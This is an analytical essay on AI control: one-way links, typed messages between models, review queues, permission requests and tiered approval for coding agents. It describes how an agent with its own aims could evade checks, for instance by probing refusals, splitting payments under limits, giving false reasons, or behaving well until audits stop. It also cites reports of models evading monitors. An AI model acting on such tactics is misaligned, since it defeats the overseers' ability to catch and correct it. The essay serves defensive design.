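| Data diode | One way | Any data | Nothing, unless someone adds a filter | On arrival | Malicious files, false readings | About half the link's speed in one reliable setup |
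| Guard | One way per route, often with a second route back | Fixed formats, documents, prose | A simple program, and often a person for exports | After the check | False values, codes hidden in prose or pictures | 1.3 milliseconds per fixed-format message, according to a vendor |
| Capability system | Two-way unless configured otherwise | Any data the receiver accepts | The kernel or a compiler | Immediately | Misuse of granted rights, timing signals | 1.6 percentage points fewer bugs fixed with TACIT, possibly by chance |
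| Question-answering AI | Question in, answer out | From one bit to free text | The reader or a proof checker | When somebody acts on the answer | Persuasion, choices among valid answers | None measured |
| Typed messages between two models | Free text in, typed values out | Numbers, yes or no, listed choices | Ordinary code | When the privileged model acts | False values | About a third fewer bugs fixed |
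| Number sequences | One way | Numbers | A format filter | When a developer trains on them | Traits of the model that wrote them | None measured |
| GitHub's buffered outputs | One way during most of a run | 45 types, many with free text | Programs and a second model | After the agent exits | Private text in a permitted comment | None published |
| Agent run from a log | Two-way | Programs and free text | Voters | After the vote | Harmful actions that the voters approve | 3 percentage points fewer tasks completed |

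The entries in the last column aren't comparable. Only the experiment with typed messages measured how much a narrow format reduced the amount of finished work. The diode figure is about speed, TACIT's agents could still write programs of any length, and the voters on the log judged ordinary scripts.

### Where a reply gets back in

Only the diode and the number sequences run strictly one way. A diode has no return fibre, and a teacher model gets no information back about its student. Engineers can also set up a one-way link in seL4, but most programs on a capability system exchange messages. In the other cases some information comes back, and how much it helps an agent get past the checks depends on its purpose.

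The Pump's acknowledgements are replies that exist to make delivery reliable, and a designer only has to control their timing. Guards often have a whole second route because people on both networks need to answer each other.

An agent run from a log needs to see each result before it can choose its next step, and seeing the refusals lets it try ten versions of a harmful script within a few minutes. TACIT's agents get the compiler's error messages, which reveal even more about what the checks reject.

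GitHub's agents have to wait longer, because they normally can't see which requests succeeded until the next run. An agent that runs every night needs ten nights to make ten attempts, which gives the maintainers ten chances to notice.

With oracles and typed messages, replies come back through people. Someone who reads an oracle's answer asks it another question, and during training the oracle also gets a reward. An assistant may answer a stranger's email, and its answer can reveal information that its owner never meant to share.

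A designer who can't remove the reply can still delay it and make it less informative. A weekly count of accepted repairs might be enough to show whether the bug-fixing agent is doing useful work, without revealing which repairs the programmer refused.

### A record, a readable message and time to stop it

Overseers want these designs to provide a complete record of what the AI did, messages they can understand, and time to stop the harmful ones. Each depends on different properties of the interface, so a design can provide one without the others.

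A complete record needs complete mediation, so that every action is logged, and append-only storage, so that log entries can't be changed or deleted. The record helps investigators afterwards but doesn't stop any action. In the GitLost leak, the request remained on record, but the private text still went out.

Narrow types make messages easier to understand, but only up to a point. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "monitorability" to mean how well the available evidence lets people follow an AI system's actions and notice when it isn't working as intended. Anyone can tell from "delete line 212" what the bug-fixing agent is doing, but a reviewer has to open the file to judge whether this is what the project's owner wants. The number sequences are an even clearer example, because people could read every number but couldn't predict what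 training on them would do.

Delaying execution leaves time to stop a message, but this helps only if a person or program checks the message during the delay. The GitLost comment was also delayed, but nobody had to read it.

A one-way link provides none of these three things by itself. Its main benefit for an overseer is that the agent learns less about the checks. For example, if the overseer reads a random tenth of the messages, an agent that gets no replies can't find out which ones were read.

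### Purpose and combined effects

The main objection to overseeing an AI through its proposed actions is that an action doesn't reveal why the agent proposed it or what effect it will have when combined with other actions. Suppose the login page crashes when a user leaves the password blank. On Monday, the bug-fixing agent proposes treating a blank password as a missing value. On Thursday, it proposes skipping a comparison whenever one of the values is missing. Programmers often make repairs like these to stop crashes, but together these two let anyone log in by leaving the password blank.

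A reviewer who approved Monday's repair may not remember it on Thursday. Comparing every pair of messages quickly becomes impractical, because *n* messages form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Ten messages form 45 pairs, and 200 form 19,900. A harmful combination may also need three or more messages.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on how agents get permission to act. It recommends deciding on each tool call separately instead of trusting an agent from the start. But it also lists limiting combined effects among the main problems that existing systems leave unsolved, and deciding on each call separately doesn't solve that problem.

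The designer could add a field for the agent's reasons, but that would bring back free text, and an agent with its own aims could lie. Leaving the reasons out would make the agent harder to monitor, because developers commonly use one model to monitor another by reading its reasoning as well as its actions. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), recent models get past monitors that see only their actions more often than earlier models did. One compromise is to store the agent's reasoning where a monitor can read it but no program acts on it. The monitor may still believe a false explanation, so it should be able to block a message but not to approve one that has failed another check.

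The objection is more serious when the worst possible message can do more damage. If an agent can only choose one of eight labels for a bug report, an overseer may be able to tolerate every possible mistake, and so not need to know the agent's purpose. Code repairs can do much more damage, so the overseer also has to examine their combined effect. The repair tool could apply a week's repairs to a copy of the program and then try to log in with a correct password, a wrong one and a blank one. This would catch the problem in the login example, but only because somebody thought to test a blank password.

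### The cost of waiting

Suppose a task takes 200 steps, each depending on the result of the one before, and a person spends five minutes reviewing each step. The agent waits 1,000 minutes, or almost 17 hours. A single review at the end takes only five minutes, but if the agent misunderstood the task at step 3, nobody finds out until it has taken another 197 steps.

Reviewing the work in batches is a compromise. The table assumes that each review takes five minutes, however many steps it covers. It also assumes that the agent makes one mistake, which is equally likely at any step, and that the next review catches it.

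| Review after every | Reviews | Total wait | Steps to redo, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 200 | 16 hours 40 minutes | 1 |
| 10 steps | 20 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 5.5 |
| 40 steps | 5 | 25 minutes | 20.5 |
| 200 steps | 1 | 5 minutes | 100.5 |

If each step takes the agent one minute, a review after every *k* steps adds 1,000/*k* minutes of waiting and about *k*/2 minutes of repeated work. The total is lowest, at roughly 45 minutes, when *k* is the square root of 2,000, or about 45 steps. In practice, longer batches take longer to read, so the best size is probably smaller. The agent also has to work on a copy between reviews, because changes to the real system could do harm before anyone looked.

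These figures assume that the reviewer is always free. When several agents share a reviewer, their messages have to queue. In the simplest model of a queue, messages arrive at random, review times vary at random around an average, and one person handles the messages in order. The mean time from a message's arrival to the end of its review is then

mean time = 1/(capacity − arrivals)

where both rates are per hour and capacity is higher than arrivals. A reviewer who can handle 10 messages an hour spends six minutes on each. If 8 arrive per hour, the mean time is 1/(10 − 8), or half an hour. At 9.5 per hour, it is two hours. An increase of 19% in the number of messages therefore makes each one take four times as long, because the reviewer has almost no spare time to catch up after a busy spell. If 12 arrive per hour, the queue grows by about two messages an hour and never clears.

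At half an hour per message, the task with 200 dependent steps would take about 100 hours of waiting instead of 17. If a second reviewer took half of the 9.5 messages that arrive each hour, the mean time would fall from two hours to about 11 minutes. The existing reviewer can get a similar improvement without a second reviewer by reading less carefully. Spending five minutes on each message instead of six would let them handle 12 an hour and cut the mean time to 24 minutes. A manager who looks only at the delay would see this less careful reading as a success.

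Agents that wait for an answer can't make the queue grow without limit. Balakrishnan and colleagues point out that when nothing fails, a LogAct log holds at most one undecided proposal at a time. If 12 such agents shared a reviewer, at most 12 proposals could be waiting, and the agents would slow down instead. An asynchronous agent doesn't lose time waiting, but it can keep adding messages while the reviewer falls further behind. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) raise this concern in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, where they describe oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene".

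### How carefully people review

A software company had this problem after its chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their level in early 2025, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its level, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

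The company kept up mainly by letting more changes through without a person reading them. The share that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer commented also fell, from about 39% to about 21%. A typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many without commenting.

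After June 2025, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. The AI-written ones didn't go through more rounds of revision, so He et al. attribute the delay mostly to a shortage of reviewers' time.

The share of changes later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. He and his colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and any slow decline in how easy the code is to maintain. The flat share is even less reassuring about a model with its own aims, because programmers reverse changes that cause visible trouble, and a well-hidden back door wouldn't cause any.

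Small teams don't seem to add reviewers either. A researcher interviewed for Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reported that even small projects with more than 30 agent-written pull requests mostly had one person reviewing each.

#### Permission requests

People are less careful still when an agent asks permission for individual commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show users are careless. Anthropic therefore ran a controlled test with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a research company replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command.

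Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. Testers refused it about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue made the testers worse, but most missed the command even when fresh. Sending people fewer requests may not be enough to make them good reviewers.

An automated check built to block destructive or irreversible commands stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. By Anthropic's figures, the testers refused only six commands that the check allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943.

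Anthropic had a commercial reason to welcome this result, because it was about to replace most permission requests with the automated check. The testers also worked in an artificial project and had no code of their own to lose. Real users may be more careful, but it would be unwise to assume they would do several times better. The test also did not cover narrow messages. A person might find a dangerous three-field repair easier to recognise than a dangerous shell command, but would still get tired of reading repair messages.

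Users also turned the checks off. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests, and by June 2026 almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a sandbox as a safer alternative that needs configuring for every new capability. Tedious checks can therefore undermine complete mediation because users bypass them, as commanders bypassed the rules between classified networks when checks were slow.

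Users rejected plans much more often than single commands, turning down 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval. Many of the rejected plans may have been unsuitable rather than dangerous. Still, the difference suggests people think harder about a meaningful piece of work than about one command out of hundreds. This favours reviewing a complete repair, with its test results, over approving each command the agent used to produce it.

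#### Trusting the author too much

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) suggests that reviewers also miss errors when they are told errors are rare. In its experiment, reviewers working from a prompt checked drafts, 30% of which contained an error. When the prompt gave the error rate as 3%, reviewers looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. When the prompt gave the true rate, reviewers looked something up in every review, and no wrong figure reached the client.

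Under the experiment's assumptions, too much trust saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but caused an average of 135 minutes of later work. Reviewers who looked at a line that exposed the wrong figure always corrected the figure, so the failures came from not looking. Prompted reviewers are only indirect evidence about how people behave at work. But the result suggests a danger when a model has been right for months, because that record gives its overseers a reason to stop checking.

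### Tasks that can wait

Code changes suit this pattern because they can sit in a separate copy until somebody approves them, programs can test them, and programmers can usually reverse a bad one. Reid and colleagues regard software as something of an exception because programs can verify the output and errors come to light quickly. In law, by contrast, a qualified person has to judge the result. In long-term planning, nobody can check whether a plan was the best available, and an early error affects every later step.

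Formal proofs suit this pattern even better than code changes. Fatigue doesn't affect a proof checker, and the agent can receive the checker's verdict inside a sealed area and try again without waiting for a person.

A written report can also wait a day for a reader, and no program has to act on it. But a report needs free text, so the interface can record and delay it without making its content easier to judge. A program could check the report's figures against the original data, leaving the reader more time to judge the arguments.

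The pattern is harder to use in live operations because review takes time. If an online shop goes down and each repair waits half an hour for review, three attempts keep it down for at least an hour and a half. The designer can keep the narrow messages and drop the delay, for example by letting an agent restart any one of 50 servers immediately, but no more than two an hour. This still limits its actions, but the agent can't repair a fault that restarting doesn't fix.

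In conversation, a message takes effect as soon as it is read, so a false promise can harm a customer immediately. Holding every sentence for approval would make the conversation unbearably slow. A company can instead let the agent talk freely but require it to request refunds through typed messages that a person or program must approve. The agent could still mislead the customer or reveal private information it can access.

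A robot arm may need to adjust its grip many times a second, so no person could approve each movement. Zhu and Cai add that physical systems wear, their sensors are uncertain, and the consequences of a mistake can't always be reversed. An AI could still choose from a list of approved jobs, such as moving tray 4 to bench 2, while a conventional controller handles the movements and stops the arm if a person comes too close. Zhu and Cai argue that a laboratory agent limited to approved procedures, with physical safety locks, may deserve more trust than an apparently harmless agent with unrestricted access to networks and passwords.

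### Making only consequential actions wait

Most tasks contain a few steps that could do serious harm and many that couldn't. An overseer can sort actions into tiers and save human attention for those that matter most. For a version of the bug-fixing agent that can run tests, the tiers might look like this:

| Action | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Read code, edit a private copy and run tests without network access | Happens immediately and goes into the log |
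| Add a missing check to an ordinary file | Waits for automatic tests |
| Change the login code or publish a new version | Waits for a person |
| Send a password or key outside the company | Never happens |

If only two of the agent's 200 steps need a five-minute review, the agent waits 10 minutes in total instead of almost 17 hours. If one message in 20 needs a person, a reviewer who handles 10 reviews an hour can supervise agents that send 160 messages an hour, though each review still takes half an hour on average, including time in the queue.

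Claude Code's auto mode is a working example. According to Anthropic, an automated check allows actions it classifies as safe, and when it blocks one, the agent usually tries another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user for approval again. The check should never allow secrets to leave, even if the user asks. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. An improved version of the check missed 7% of attacks devised by the safety company Apollo Research, so the tiers still need a person or a fixed rule where one failure would be serious.

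Somebody other than the agent has to assign each action to a tier. If the agent could mark its own requests as routine, it could avoid review. The tier also has to depend on the action's consequences. A programmer can easily reverse a change to the login code, but can't undo what a thief did with customers' accounts while the change was live.

An agent may also divide one consequential action into many small ones. If payments above £100 need approval, it can move almost £5,000 without approval by making 50 payments of £99. A daily limit of £500 would stop most of this, because it applies to the total. Limits like this are easy to write for money or numbers of messages, but nobody has a similar way to add up the effects of 50 code changes.

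The overseer also has to decide when a type of action is safe enough to skip human review. *Counting the Bandages* proposes requiring about 3/*q* clean audits in a row, where *q* is the highest acceptable error rate. If the real error rate were *q*, the chance of finding no errors in that many audits would be (1 − *q*) raised to the power 3/*q*, or about 5%. An organisation that can tolerate one bad repair in 100 would need about 300 clean audits. If it can tolerate only one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000, which would take 3,000 hours at six minutes each.

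This calculation works for mistakes that happen at a steady rate, but a model with its own aims could send 300 good repairs and hold back the bad one until the reviews stop. The overseer can make this riskier for the model by continuing to review a random sample of messages without revealing which ones. But if the overseer reads one message in ten, a single harmful message still has a 90% chance of going unread, so actions that could do irreversible harm should stay in the tier that always waits for review.
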